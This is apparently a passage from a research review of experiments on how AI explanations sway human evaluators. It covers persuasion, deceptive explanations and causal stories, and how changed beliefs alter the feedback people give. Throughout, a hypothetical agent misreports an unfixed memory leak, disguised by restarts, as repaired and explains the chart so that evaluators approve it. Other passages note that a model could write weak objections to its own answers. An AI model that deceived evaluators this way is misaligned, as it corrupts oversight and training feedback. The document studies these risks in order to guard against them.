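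The sample is too small to say much about that rate. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 14 points between two groups. The true margin is probably wider, because this calculation treats every judgement as independent, but each participant made several judgements and everyone shared four of the problems. The four-point rise with a one-sided argument and the seven-point fall with arguments for and against are both well inside the 14-point margin. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests in their results.

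Acceptance of right answers changed more, rising by 14 points with a one-sided argument and 15 with a reasoning trace. These increases are close to the smallest the sample could detect. In the raw numbers, every kind of explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, widening the gap in acceptance from 6 points with no explanation to between 15 and 21 points. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract, which calls traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative". The experiment suggests that explanations make people more likely to accept right answers, but it doesn't settle whether they also make people accept more wrong ones.

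Two-sided explanations had the lowest false positive rate, and the idea is reasonable but needs a larger trial. In the one example that Palod and colleagues print, the answer, to an integral, is correct. The argument for it works through the solution, while the argument against it lists possible errors, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or dropping a factor of one half, without finding one. If objections to wrong answers tend to be more specific, that difference could help readers judge which answers are right. But nobody was training DeepSeek V3 on the participants' approval. A model trained that way could get more reward by writing weak objections to its own answers, which is one reason some researchers have separate models debate each other instead.

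Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which DeepSeek V3 had written afterwards without seeing how R1 reached the answer, and for 56.5% of the actual reasoning traces. Feeling that they understood was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer more often than when they found it unhelpful (86.7% vs. 35.6%), but judged it correctly less often (55.8% vs. 66.7%).

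### Whether readers can check the argument

The clearest evidence that explanations can improve judgement comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly, and all four groups of students saw its answers. One group saw only the answers. The second also saw ChatGPT-5's explanation, the third saw an explanation written by a human expert, and the fourth saw the probability the model gave each option.

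With ChatGPT-5's explanations, students agreed with its correct answers 89.2% of the time, up from 62.5%. They also rejected its wrong answers and picked the right one more often, with the rate rising from 27.5% to 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. Persuasion alone cannot explain that accuracy, because a student who accepted every AI answer would have scored 60%.

A student can reject the AI's wrong answer and still pick another wrong option, so recovery is not quite the reverse of the false positive rate. The recovery figures give only upper limits on how often students accepted wrong answers, 52.5% with explanations and 72.5% without. The samples are also small, with 20 students per group, and the rise in recovery, from 22 to 38 out of 80 judgements, comes from just four wrong answers. If the reasoning was visibly faulty in two of them, that could have produced much of the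 effect. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests an error in one of the two. Further tests support the accuracy result, which looks secure for these ten questions.

The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people infer the missing panel from a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation, which was either text or a heat map of the image. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence stayed flat after the answer and rose only after the explanation. In a second experiment with 100 students, those who read a language model's explanations recovered from 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

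These results may differ because explanations help when readers can check them. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the argument with the passage. The facts in Marusich and colleagues' tables leave it uncertain whether a particular student passed a course, so comparing an explanation with those facts would not settle the answer. Kim and colleagues' participants could not verify Theta's facts without opening a link, but some caught a contradiction within the text.

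Palod and colleagues' results fit this account loosely. Among people who thought they might solve the problem given time, accuracy was 47.4% with no explanation and 61.0% with a one-sided argument. The difference was smaller among those who said they could not solve it, with accuracy of 46.7% and 51.2%. Each subgroup had fewer than 25 people, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Other results show that checking must be both possible and easy. The visual puzzles also had all the evidence on the screen, but Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers struggled to translate a verbal explanation back into shapes. The people in *To Believe or Not To Believe* had the document in front of them, and explanations still led them to miss errors.

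The quality of the explanation matters too. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues. On the same LSAT questions, those explanations raised agreement with correct answers only to 68.3% and recovery to 36.2%, so the type of question alone cannot account for the gain from ChatGPT-5's explanations. Students rated the model's explanations as clearer. The visual and logical experiments used different models as well as different tasks, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the cause. A better test would keep the questions, answers and explanations the same and vary only how easily readers could check them.

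The evaluator of the leaking server is worse off than the law-school test takers, because the chart doesn't show whether the sawtooth explanation applies to this program.

### Repeated advice and feedback

Evaluators usually judge many outputs from the same policy, so they might learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this over a series of conversations. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mainly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an advisor. The advisor was usually a language model, and the researchers had instructed it to argue for a particular answer.

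In the third experiment, 420 students had either a helpful advisor, which argued for the right answer on the first four questions, or an unhelpful one, which argued for the wrong answer on all four. Half the students learned after each question whether they had got it right. The fifth question was always one the student had originally answered correctly, with average confidence of 95%, and both advisors argued for the wrong answer. For comparison, some students saw only a one-line hint naming the supposed correct answer, with no conversation. The table gives the share who switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

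| | After helpful advice | After unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint only, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint only, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Conversations persuaded people to switch answers much more often than hints did (42% against 17% overall, p < 0.001). Every switch was from a right answer to a wrong one, so this is direct evidence that arguments can raise the false positive rate. However, the advisor in a conversation could do more than explain. It could also respond to objections and flatter people, and flattery was associated with greater success across the experiments.

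On the earlier questions, arguments helped people tell true answers from false ones. When students who had no feedback disagreed with the advisor, conversations persuaded them 81% of the time if the advisor argued for a true answer and 48% if it argued for a false one. Hints showed no such advantage for the truth, persuading students 25% of the time for true answers and 32% for false ones. Jones and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the advantage of true arguments did not appear on the first question of this experiment.

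In the four experiments combined, the persuasive advantage of true answers over false ones grew with how confident the person had been. It was only about one point at 50% confidence but about 17 points at 90%, mostly because people who were confident and right were harder to mislead. This supports the idea that readers need something to check an argument against, which here was what they already knew.

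Some of the advantage may also have come from the model giving up. Across the four experiments, the language models abandoned their position in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a falsehood. All of these retreats came from GPT-4.5, which the first three experiments used. The fourth used GPT-5, which did not retreat once in 702 conversations. A model's retreat is a useful clue for the reader, like the contradictions in Kim and colleagues' explanations, but later models may not provide it.

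Feedback made students much less willing to follow an advisor that had been wrong. Without feedback, the advisor's record made no reliable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. An earlier experiment without feedback ended on a question that people were unsure about. The helpful advisor persuaded 90% of participants and the unhelpful one 89%, even though participants rated the unhelpful advisor as being wrong more often.

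Feedback taught students whom to trust but did not make them better at spotting bad arguments. Those who had learned that their advisor was reliable were the most likely to be persuaded by it to abandon a correct answer. In training, evaluators could therefore approve a policy's occasional errors because it is usually right. In Marusich and colleagues' study, participants also learned after every choice whether they had been correct, yet explanations still increased their reliance on wrong predictions. GPT-4o was right often enough in that study that most of the feedback would have encouraged participants to follow it.

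Evaluators in ordinary RLHF are often closer to the students who got no feedback, because developers rely on them most for work that is hard to score. They may accept many wrong answers that come with explanations and never learn that the answers were wrong.

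## How explanations change beliefs and causal understanding

An evaluator can accept a wrong answer without accepting the explanation that came with it. The acceptance rate looks the same whether evaluators approve the nightly restart only because the agent sounds competent or also adopt the sawtooth rule and apply it to other servers.

Economists have a theory of how one person changes another's interpretation of evidence they can both see, and several experiments without AI have tested parts of it. The experiments with AI mostly measure whether people agree with a claim after reading an argument for it. People can change their minds about a claim without changing their view of what causes what, so those results are weaker evidence about the evaluator's world model than they first appear.

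### A new reading of the same evidence

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) analyses a listener who has the facts but needs help making sense of them. The persuader offers an account of how likely those facts would be under each possibility, which the paper calls a model. The persuader cannot change the facts or the listener's prior, which is the probability the listener gave each possibility before seeing the facts. The listener compares the offered account with their own, keeps the one that makes the observed facts more likely, and uses it to update their prior by Bayes' rule.

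For the leaking server there are two possibilities, that the leak is fixed and that it is not. The fit of an account is the overall probability it gives to the chart that the evaluator saw:

fit = prior × P(chart if fixed) + (1 − prior) × P(chart if not fixed)

belief that the leak is fixed = prior × P(chart if fixed) / fit

Suppose the evaluator starts with a prior of 0.5 that the leak is fixed. They think a sawtooth is unlikely if the leak is fixed and more likely if it is not. After reading the agent's explanation, they think a sawtooth is more likely if the leak is fixed.

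| | P(chart if fixed) | P(chart if not fixed) | Fit | Belief that the leak is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's own account | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Agent's explanation | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The agent's explanation fits the chart twice as well, so the evaluator adopts it, and their belief rises from 0.2 to 0.95. These are the two values that the earlier worked example assumed. The evaluator correctly applied a test that seems sensible, but the test fails because an explanation can fit the chart well and still be false.

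A persuader who has already seen the facts has an advantage. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor who assumes a constant chance of success predicts that the sixth company will succeed with probability 57%. The entrepreneur says that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, and the prediction rises to 80%. Even if the chance of success never changed, the entrepreneur's story fits the record about five times as well (the record has a probability of 8.3% under the story and 1.7% under the investor's assumption), because the entrepreneur chose the break to match the record. An agent that writes its explanation after seeing the chart can fit its story to the chart in the same way.

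### What limits the persuader

The theory also puts a ceiling on persuasion. No account can give the chart a probability above 1 if the leak is fixed. By the second formula, then, the evaluator's belief under any account is at most the prior divided by that account's fit. The evaluator also rejects any account that fits worse than their own. Putting these together,

belief after persuasion ≤ prior / fit of the listener's own account

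In the server example this gives 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, which sets no limit, since probabilities can't exceed 1. But if the evaluator's own account had given the chart a probability of 0.8, no explanation could raise their belief above 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, which is below the roughly 0.73 at which they would rate the restart above the repair. A person can't learn much from evidence they already expected, whoever interprets it, so the evaluators most open to a new interpretation are those who find the chart puzzling.

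Whether the explanation succeeds also depends on the evaluator's prior. Suppose the evaluator knows that agents rarely fix leaks and starts at 0.1. The evaluator's own account then fits with probability 0.37 and the agent's with only 0.14, because under the agent's explanation the sawtooth is near-proof of something that seldom happens. The evaluator rejects the explanation as too good to be true. With these numbers, it succeeds only if the prior is above about 0.29. For an evaluator who starts at 0.1, even the best possible explanation could not raise the belief above 0.27.

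Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that whether more evidence protects the evaluator depends on how open that evidence is to interpretation. Suppose the evaluator sees a second week with the same sawtooth and treats it as independent of the first. Without the explanation, their belief that the leak is fixed drops from 0.2 to about 0.06. With the explanation, it rises from 0.95 to more than 0.99. The explanation also now fits about five times as well as their own account, up from twice as well. Another month of charts would make things worse. A log entry recording a restart every midnight would help far more, because it leaves much less room for interpretation.

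Hearing the truth from someone else does not reliably help the evaluator. Suppose a colleague says that nightly restarts always produce this chart on a leaking server. That account might give the chart a probability of 1 if the leak remains and 0.1 if it is fixed. Its fit is then 0.55, slightly above the agent's 0.5. But the agent could reply that a fixed server always produces this chart and a leaking one does so a fifth of the time. This raises the agent's fit to 0.6 and the evaluator's belief that the leak is fixed to 0.83. Each side can keep raising its fit until both say the chart was certain to appear whether or not the leak was fixed. The chart then carries no information, and the evaluator returns to the prior of 0.5. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that, with two or more persuaders and a listener open to any account, returning to the prior is always one possible equilibrium.

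These results depend on a listener who never invents an account, ignores the persuader's motives and doesn't discount a story for being composed after the fact. The listener also picks one account and drops the other. In an extension where the listener averages the accounts instead, the main results reportedly hold, but the numbers change. An evaluator who thought the two accounts equally plausible beforehand would give the agent's account twice the weight of their own, because it fits twice as well. Their belief would be one third of 0.2 plus two thirds of 0.95, or 0.70, and the repair would still rank just above the restart. How far an explanation shifts belief therefore depends a good deal on whether real people choose between accounts or average them.

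### Causal stories

Probabilities alone don't explain why a fixed server should produce a sawtooth. *A Model of Competing Narratives* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2020) represents a story as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects without forming loops. The story draws the listener's attention to certain correlations in the data and specifies which way the causes run. Even if all the correlations are real, a listener who combines them according to a graph with the wrong arrows will reach a false conclusion about what an action achieves.

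Their foreign-policy example shows how much the direction of a causal arrow can matter. A government is deciding whether to impose sanctions on a hostile regime. In the example, sanctions strengthen nationalism in the rival country, and the regime falls only when nationalism is weak, but sanctions have no effect on whether it falls. In one story, nationalism is a lever through which sanctions help keep the regime in power, so a soft policy will bring the regime down. In the other, nationalism is an outside condition that sanctions can exploit when it weakens, so a tough policy will work. The two stories use the same facts and the same three variables but imply opposite policies, neither of which affects whether the regime falls.

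The false explanation of the server's chart has the lever structure. Since either a restart or a garbage collector can produce a sawtooth, the true graph has two arrows pointing into the chart:

restart → sawtooth ← healthy memory management

The evaluator instead hears that the agent's change produced the sawtooth and that the sawtooth shows memory is now healthy. Both claims rest on real correlations, since sawtooth charts did begin after the agent's change and do often accompany healthy programs.

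Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, tested whether people fall for this reversal. They showed participants a small table in which each row listed a choice (blue or green), a symbol and an outcome (on or off). Participants earned money when the outcome was on. In the main table the choice had no effect, since half the blue rows and half the green rows were on. But one symbol appeared only in rows that were both blue and on. Participants then read a message containing two true statements, that the symbol appeared only with blue and that the outcome was always on when the symbol appeared, and a recommendation to choose blue more often.

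Someone who believes the chain from choice to symbol to outcome will calculate

P(on if blue) = ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔

The first term covers the blue rows with the symbol, which are always on. The mistake is the ⅓, which is the share of all rows without the symbol that are on. Blue rows without the symbol are never on, so the correct figure is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, which anyone could have found by counting the blue rows.

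Participants set how often to play blue on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving away from 0.5 cost them money, so 0.5 was the best setting. Someone who fully believed the chain would have chosen 0.75. Another message described the same table as if the choice and the symbol each affected the outcome directly, and recommended green. Average settings after the two messages differed by 0.18 (p < 0.001), in the directions the theory predicts, but by less. The online sample had about 1,500 people, and 103 university students in a laboratory gave similar results.

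The chain message also influenced people when it was harmful. In another version of the table, green raised the chance of a good outcome from one third to two thirds, and the best setting was 0.25. Many people who read the message set the dial above 0.5, which made the good outcome less likely than a coin toss would have.

Participants who changed their settings might only have been following advice. To test this, Charles and Kendall paired the chain message with a table that lacked the pattern the message described. Even so, 47% of the online participants and 27% of the students moved their settings at least slightly in the recommended direction. The messages' effects with the original table were much the same when these participants were excluded, so following advice does not by itself explain those effects.

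*Causal Persuasion* (2026) assumes people are better at checking explanations, so that even a naive listener rejects a causal account that the data contradict. It cites an experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen in which people were very good at this. The difference may come from the task, since Charles and Kendall counted even a tiny movement as a failure and framed the message as advice that might or might not be useful. Either way, checking for contradictions would not protect the evaluator in the server example, because the sawtooth is consistent with the false explanation. *Causal Persuasion* also describes a sophisticated listener, who accepts a causal account only if the data rule out every alternative. An evaluator like this would reject the agent's false explanation, but would also reject the same explanation if it were true and the chart alone could not prove it.

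### Mixing accounts and inventing them

To measure causal belief directly, Charles and Kendall asked roughly 500 participants how likely it was that the choice affected the symbol and the symbol affected the outcome, and paid them for careful answers. Of the participants who had seen two competing messages, 92% gave some probability to both causal accounts, and their settings fell between those that each message produced alone. People who believed the chain more strongly tended to play blue more often. Even a message that summarised the true relationship and recommended 0.5 only reduced the effect of the chain message.

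Real people seem to behave more like the listener who averages than the one who picks a single account. For the leaking server, this suggests that an evaluator who hears the sawtooth explanation might end up nearer 0.70 than 0.95, and would still partly believe the false account after a later correction.

The theory's passive listener is unrealistic in another way, because many participants had evidently found a causal story in the table before they read any message. At that point, only a quarter of participants chose a setting near 0.5, and about half leaned towards blue, as the chain would suggest. The chain message and the opposite message moved people by similar amounts when each contradicted what the person already thought. The chain message did better overall because more people already leaned towards its conclusion. An explanation may therefore succeed partly because of a mistake the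 evaluator was already inclined to make, and an agent does not need to be a skilled persuader to benefit from that.

To see these stories directly, the researchers asked 201 people to study the tables and write advice for later participants. Writers of winning entries earned money for each reader who called the advice helpful, so they had a reason to sound helpful but no reason to mislead. For the main table, 37% of entries gave the correct advice, 14.5% described the false chain, and only 2% described the opposite story. People who wrote chain advice followed it themselves, so most seem to have believed it. When 401 new participants read the winning entries, the chain advice still misled them, moving their choices about as far as the researchers' own messages had.

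In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) ran an experiment closer to Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, in which one person proposes an explanation of objective information to another. The explanations systematically shifted beliefs, and their persuasiveness depended heavily on how well they fit the facts. This supports the idea that people judge an explanation by its fit, and is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that contradictory explanations persuaded fewer people to accept wrong answers.

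Eliaz and Spiegler assume instead that people adopt whichever story promises the better future. In their theory, a comforting mistake does a citizen little harm because one person has almost no influence on policy. Mistakes did have consequences for Charles and Kendall's participants, who mixed the stories. Paid raters who will never run the server are perhaps more like the citizens, since they lose nothing by believing the hopeful story that the leak is fixed.

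### Explanations for wrong verdicts

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 589 participants rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI system's verdict on each headline and could revise their rating. Half saw only "true" or "false". The others also saw a reason, which the researchers generated by asking GPT-3 to complete a sentence such as "This is false because". About half the verdicts were wrong. The researchers call an explanation deceptive if it supports a wrong verdict, regardless of how it was produced.

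A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by a further 0.32 (p = 0.009). For true headlines, the researchers report that a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, most of the effect came from the verdict alone.

The paper's title refers to its finding that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and people's existing beliefs may explain the difference. If someone already suspects that a headline is false, an honest explanation that agrees can't change their rating much, but a deceptive one that disagrees can. The result does not establish that falsehood is more convincing in itself.

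Danry and colleagues also classified the explanations as logically valid or invalid. An explanation was valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict, and invalid otherwise. Belief in false headlines was an estimated 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (p = 0.02). For true headlines, the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that teaching people to spot bad logic could help protect them.

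Checking the logic would help only with some explanations. One headline falsely reported that Elon Musk had offered to buy and then delete Facebook. The deceptive explanation, which the researchers classed as valid, stated that Musk had offered to buy Facebook. Its logic had no gap because it made up the fact it needed. Another explanation supported a false story about a Planned Parenthood event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a bus tour, which a reader can recognise as irrelevant. The sawtooth explanation is more like the one about Musk. If sawtooth charts always meant healthy memory, this server would be healthy, so an evaluator who checked only the logic would approve the explanation.

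Participants' own traits did not clearly protect them either. People who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers showed no significant advantage. People who said they trusted AI were more easily misled by bare verdicts, but trust did not significantly increase the extra effect of explanations. People who called themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after deceptive explanations (0.18 points, p = 0.02). In Jones and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people who were confident and right were harder to mislead. The results could differ because people who rate themselves as knowledgeable don't necessarily know the answer.

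An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), also includes about 600 participants who judged trivia instead of headlines, for a total of 1,192 people and 23,840 ratings. For trivia, explanations had no significant effect beyond the bare verdict's, and the estimate for false statements was almost zero (0.01 points). Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less convincing when they have little stake in the answer. The bare verdicts also changed beliefs more for trivia than for headlines, which left less room for explanations to add to the effect. Explanations may have the most influence on evaluators who have their own view and would otherwise resist the AI's verdict.

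All of these results measure agreement. A participant who came to believe the Musk headline had acquired a false belief about one event, but the experiment did not test whether they had changed their mind about how anything works. Participants rated each headline within moments of reading the explanation, so the results don't show whether the belief lasted. GPT-3 was also much weaker than current models, so the effect of current models' explanations may differ in size.

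### How far beliefs move, and for how long

An average change in belief can hide large differences between conversations. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 argue with people about questions such as whether social media make people stupid. They asked for people's opinions before the conversation and after every message. A clustering method sorted 84 conversations into two groups. In 44 of them, people ended only about 0.04 closer to GPT-5's position on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other 40, they moved about 0.44 closer, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back.

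The average movement across both groups is about 0.23, which describes neither group. The split is less certain, because the method would have produced two groups from almost any data, and Moore and colleagues say the groups differ mainly in total movement. Because of the early jump and partial retreat, a rating collected just after an explanation may capture the evaluator's belief near its highest point.

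Language models did not reproduce this pattern well when they played the listener. An ordinary simulated listener changed its belief more when the persuader just repeated that a proposition was true or false than when GPT-5 argued for it. In one conversation, its belief went from 0.03 to 0.92 after repetition alone. A version with an explicit network of related beliefs, which the researchers updated by rule after each message, behaved more like a person. So experiments on simulated listeners can be misleading about which explanations change people's minds.

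Current AI systems can persuade people very effectively when they try. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI outperformed debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that persuasion can change what people do, but not whether the donors learned anything, true or false, about what their money would achieve.

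Brief covert arguments, even when repeated, appear to change opinions much less than one openly persuasive conversation. In an experiment with 3,160 people, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single open conversation. The two approaches differed in more than secrecy, since the open conversation was devoted to the policy.

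An agent's explanation of its work falls between the two. It is open and directly about what the evaluator is judging, but it is usually short, and the evaluator may not argue back. People also tend to have firmer views about economic policy than about memory charts, so the 1-point result is only weak evidence that technical explanations have small effects. It is still evidence that repeated slanted remarks don't always add up to a large change in belief.

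Conversations with AI can change beliefs even after the persuasion stops. Moore and colleagues cite work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which such conversations reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, with effects that lasted for weeks. But those conversations moved people away from false beliefs. Belief in a false technical rule might fade faster, especially if the evaluator later sees a server crash.

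### Applying the lesson elsewhere

A causal belief picked up from a misleading explanation would do the most damage to training if evaluators also applied it to work that came without one. Some evidence that stories shape later judgements comes from economics. Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 10,000 American households and 100 experts about the economy and drew their answers as causal graphs. In experiments, they showed that causal stories affect what households expect inflation to do and how they interpret new information. The second effect matters more here because it means a causal story can influence how people read later evidence.

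A persuader could supply the interpretation before the evaluator sees the evidence. Aina's *Tailored Stories* studies persuaders who explain what various possible observations would mean without knowing which of them the listener will see. An agent might tell the evaluator that a sawtooth chart would show healthy memory management and a flat one would show a successful repair, so either chart would count in the agent's favour. This is a theoretical possibility, and it does not require the agent to control the evidence or know what it will be.

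Charles and Kendall's experiments show only slight evidence of carry-over from one table to the next. When participants wrote advice about a table with no correlations, only 1.5% (about three people) described a chain or an opposite story that the data could not support, and most of those had already seen the table in which such a pattern existed. This suggests that most participants looked for a new causal story in each table, although the tables had abstract labels and nobody had told participants that one table was relevant to the next.

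Bauer and colleagues provide more direct evidence about AI in *Expl(AI)ned* (2023). They found that explanations changed how people weighed the available information, and that this also affected their decisions in other tasks. If evaluators behave the same way, an explanation attached to one piece of work could change how they judge the next. Weighing information differently is closer to a change in world model than agreeing with a headline is, but it doesn't measure what people believe about causes. An evaluator might rely less on memory charts because they now think a sawtooth pattern is healthy, or only because they find charts hard to read.

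## How a changed causal belief changes the feedback

A false belief about causes affects training only if it changes the evaluator's feedback. Shaheen and colleagues measured both beliefs and feedback in the same people in a randomised trial. Participants read a short text about how the ground behaves in a simple game, reported their beliefs about the ground, and then gave three kinds of feedback on routes across it.

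### Elfie and the cliff edge

The 211 participants helped Elfie the Elf plan a walk to a cookie. Each map was a grid of 6 by 12 tiles with between 12 and 25 holes. The goal was always to reach the cookie without falling into a hole, but the best route depended on the ground. Elfie could take the short way past the holes on firm ground, but a detour was worth the extra steps on slippery ground, where Elfie had a one-in-three chance of sliding towards a hole from any tile beside it. The researchers calculated the best routes for both kinds of ground, scoring each step −1, the cookie 10 and a hole −100.

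Half the participants, chosen at random, saw grassy maps and the rest saw icy ones. As a baseline, they rated from 1 to 5 how likely Elfie was to slip on a path along the cliff edge, and drew some routes themselves. Each participant then read one of two texts, also assigned at random. One began "Relax" and described stable ground where cliff edges were completely safe, while the other began "BE CAREFUL!" and described extremely slippery tiles that sloped towards the cliffs. Participants then re-rated the risk of slipping and played three games in random order.

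In the comparison game, participants picked one of two routes, one suited to firm ground and the other to slippery ground. In the correction game, they dragged points on a route already on the map. In the intervention game, they placed up to five obstacles, and Elfie followed the plan until it reached an obstacle, then replanned from there. Participants never saw Elfie walk any of these routes, so they could not learn from the result whether the text was right.

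All three games used the same score:

score = (distance from firm-ground routes + 125 − distance from slippery-ground routes) / 2

The distance comes from dynamic time warping, which measures how far apart two paths are even if one has more steps. A straight path and one that follows the edge of the map are 125 apart. If the best routes for slippery and firm ground differ by that much, a person who chooses exactly the slippery-ground route scores 125, and one who chooses exactly the firm-ground route scores 0. A high score therefore means cautious feedback. The researchers averaged five rounds of each game and converted the results to standard deviations.

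### How much of the effect ran through belief

Comparing the two groups' scores shows whether the text changed the feedback, but not why. Mediation analysis tries to divide the effect between a proposed intermediate step, here the belief about slipping, and everything else. It uses three estimates. The first, *a*, is how much the text changed the belief. The second, *b*, is how much more cautious the feedback was when the belief in danger was stronger, among people who had read the same text. The third, *c′*, is the difference in feedback that remains between the two texts among people with the same belief. Then

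total effect = a × b + c′

The product a × b is the indirect effect, which runs through the belief, and c′ is the direct effect. In the table below, a negative effect means that, compared with the warning, the reassuring text lowered perceived risk or made feedback less cautious. The last two rows follow from the figures Shaheen and colleagues report.

| | Grassy maps | Icy maps |
|---|---|---|
| Text → perceived risk (a) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
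| Perceived risk → feedback (b) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (a × b) | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| Direct effect (c′) | −0.475 | −0.662 |
| Total effect | −1.068 | −0.989 |
| Share through measured belief | 56% | 33% |

The text changed the feedback by about one standard deviation on both kinds of map, which is a large effect. The 95% intervals for the indirect effect through belief exclude zero (−0.920 to −0.292 on grass and −0.547 to −0.149 on ice). If we treat the total effects as exact, the share of the effect that came through belief could be anywhere from 27% to 86% on grass and from 15% to 55% on ice. The difference between the two indirect effects was not statistically significant, so the trial does not establish that belief mattered more on grass.

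Shaheen and colleagues also found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback in either the indirect or the direct effect. They conclude that a developer cannot avoid the problem just by asking people for corrections instead of preferences.

The estimates of *a* and of the total effect are well supported because the texts were randomly assigned. The estimate of *b* is weaker because, as Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, randomly assigning the treatment does not randomly assign the intermediate step, here the belief. A naturally cautious person might rate the edge as dangerous and also prefer long routes for other reasons, which would make the belief look more influential than it was. The baseline rating and routes help correct for this, but only as far as they capture such differences.

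Measurement error works in the other direction. A single rating from 1 to 5 measures a belief only roughly, so part of the belief's effect is counted in the direct effect. Schuler and colleagues give an example in which a scale with a reliability of 0.80, often considered acceptable, makes the indirect effect about 20% too small. If that applied here, the corrected shares would be about 69% on grass and 41% on ice.

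The problem can be much worse when a text changes everyone's belief in the same way. Han and Lee (2024), in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, simulated experiments in which the researcher tries to change a psychological state, measures it to check that it changed, and uses that measurement as the intermediate step. In one setting, the treatment controlled the state perfectly and the state was related to the outcome, but the measurement was noisy. The average indirect effect was close to zero (−0.069) because the treatment already determined each person's state, so the noisy measurement added no information. The Elfie texts did not control belief this completely, but the example shows that a large direct effect does not prove belief was unimportant.

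### What else the text could have done

Some participants may have just complied with the text. An opening like "BE CAREFUL!" could lead people to stay away from the edge whatever they think of the ground. The researchers tried to limit this by describing the ground and never telling participants which route to choose. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) estimated how much people's behaviour changes when they learn what a researcher hopes to find. Their bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations across 11 classic tasks. The direct effects in the Elfie trial are roughly four and five times as large, so an ordinary wish to please the researchers probably does not explain all of them.

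Still, these participants may have been unusually compliant. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* describes earlier research in which such effects appeared consistently only in small, in-person student samples and when the cues were especially obvious. The Elfie games were online, but most players were students and the cue was obvious. Compliance could also have inflated the indirect effect, since participants eager to cooperate might both report a higher risk and choose a longer route.

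The texts may have changed beliefs that the rating did not cover, such as how well Elfie would cope on a slope. They may also have changed how much people valued caution, or made the planning feel harder, a possibility that Shaheen and colleagues raise. These distinctions hardly matter to a developer who wants to know whether a message changes feedback, but they matter more to someone trying to correct the feedback, because a correction for false beliefs would not remove the effect of simple compliance.

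### From the game to an agent's explanation

The trial directly supports the second link in the chain from explanation to policy, that people whose beliefs have changed give different feedback. But its conditions favoured this result in several ways. The experimenters presented the texts as new information, and participants had no reason to suspect a motive, whereas an agent explaining its own restart has an interest in how it is judged. The texts also flatly contradicted each other ("completely safe" and "extremely slippery"), while a remark about memory charts might change a belief only slightly.

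No participants read a neutral text, so the results do not show whether the reassurance made people bolder or the warning made them more careful. The leaking server example depends on reassurance making people bolder. The texts in the study also applied equally to every route on the map, whereas an agent's explanation usually comes with one piece of work and is meant to favour it.

The sample was narrow, since 81.4% of participants were undergraduates, the average age was 20, and nearly everyone was affiliated with Arizona State University. Professional raters might be harder to sway, or might follow written guidance even more readily. Shaheen and colleagues did not train a policy on the feedback, so the trial does not show whether a policy would learn to supply such texts itself.

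Seeing Elfie walk might have corrected some false beliefs, but the researchers point out that a cautious user may keep stopping the agent before it tries the action that would prove the user wrong. With the leaking server, reassurance could also leave a false belief uncorrected, since an evaluator who thinks the chart is healthy has no reason to open the log.

### What a learner makes of a false belief

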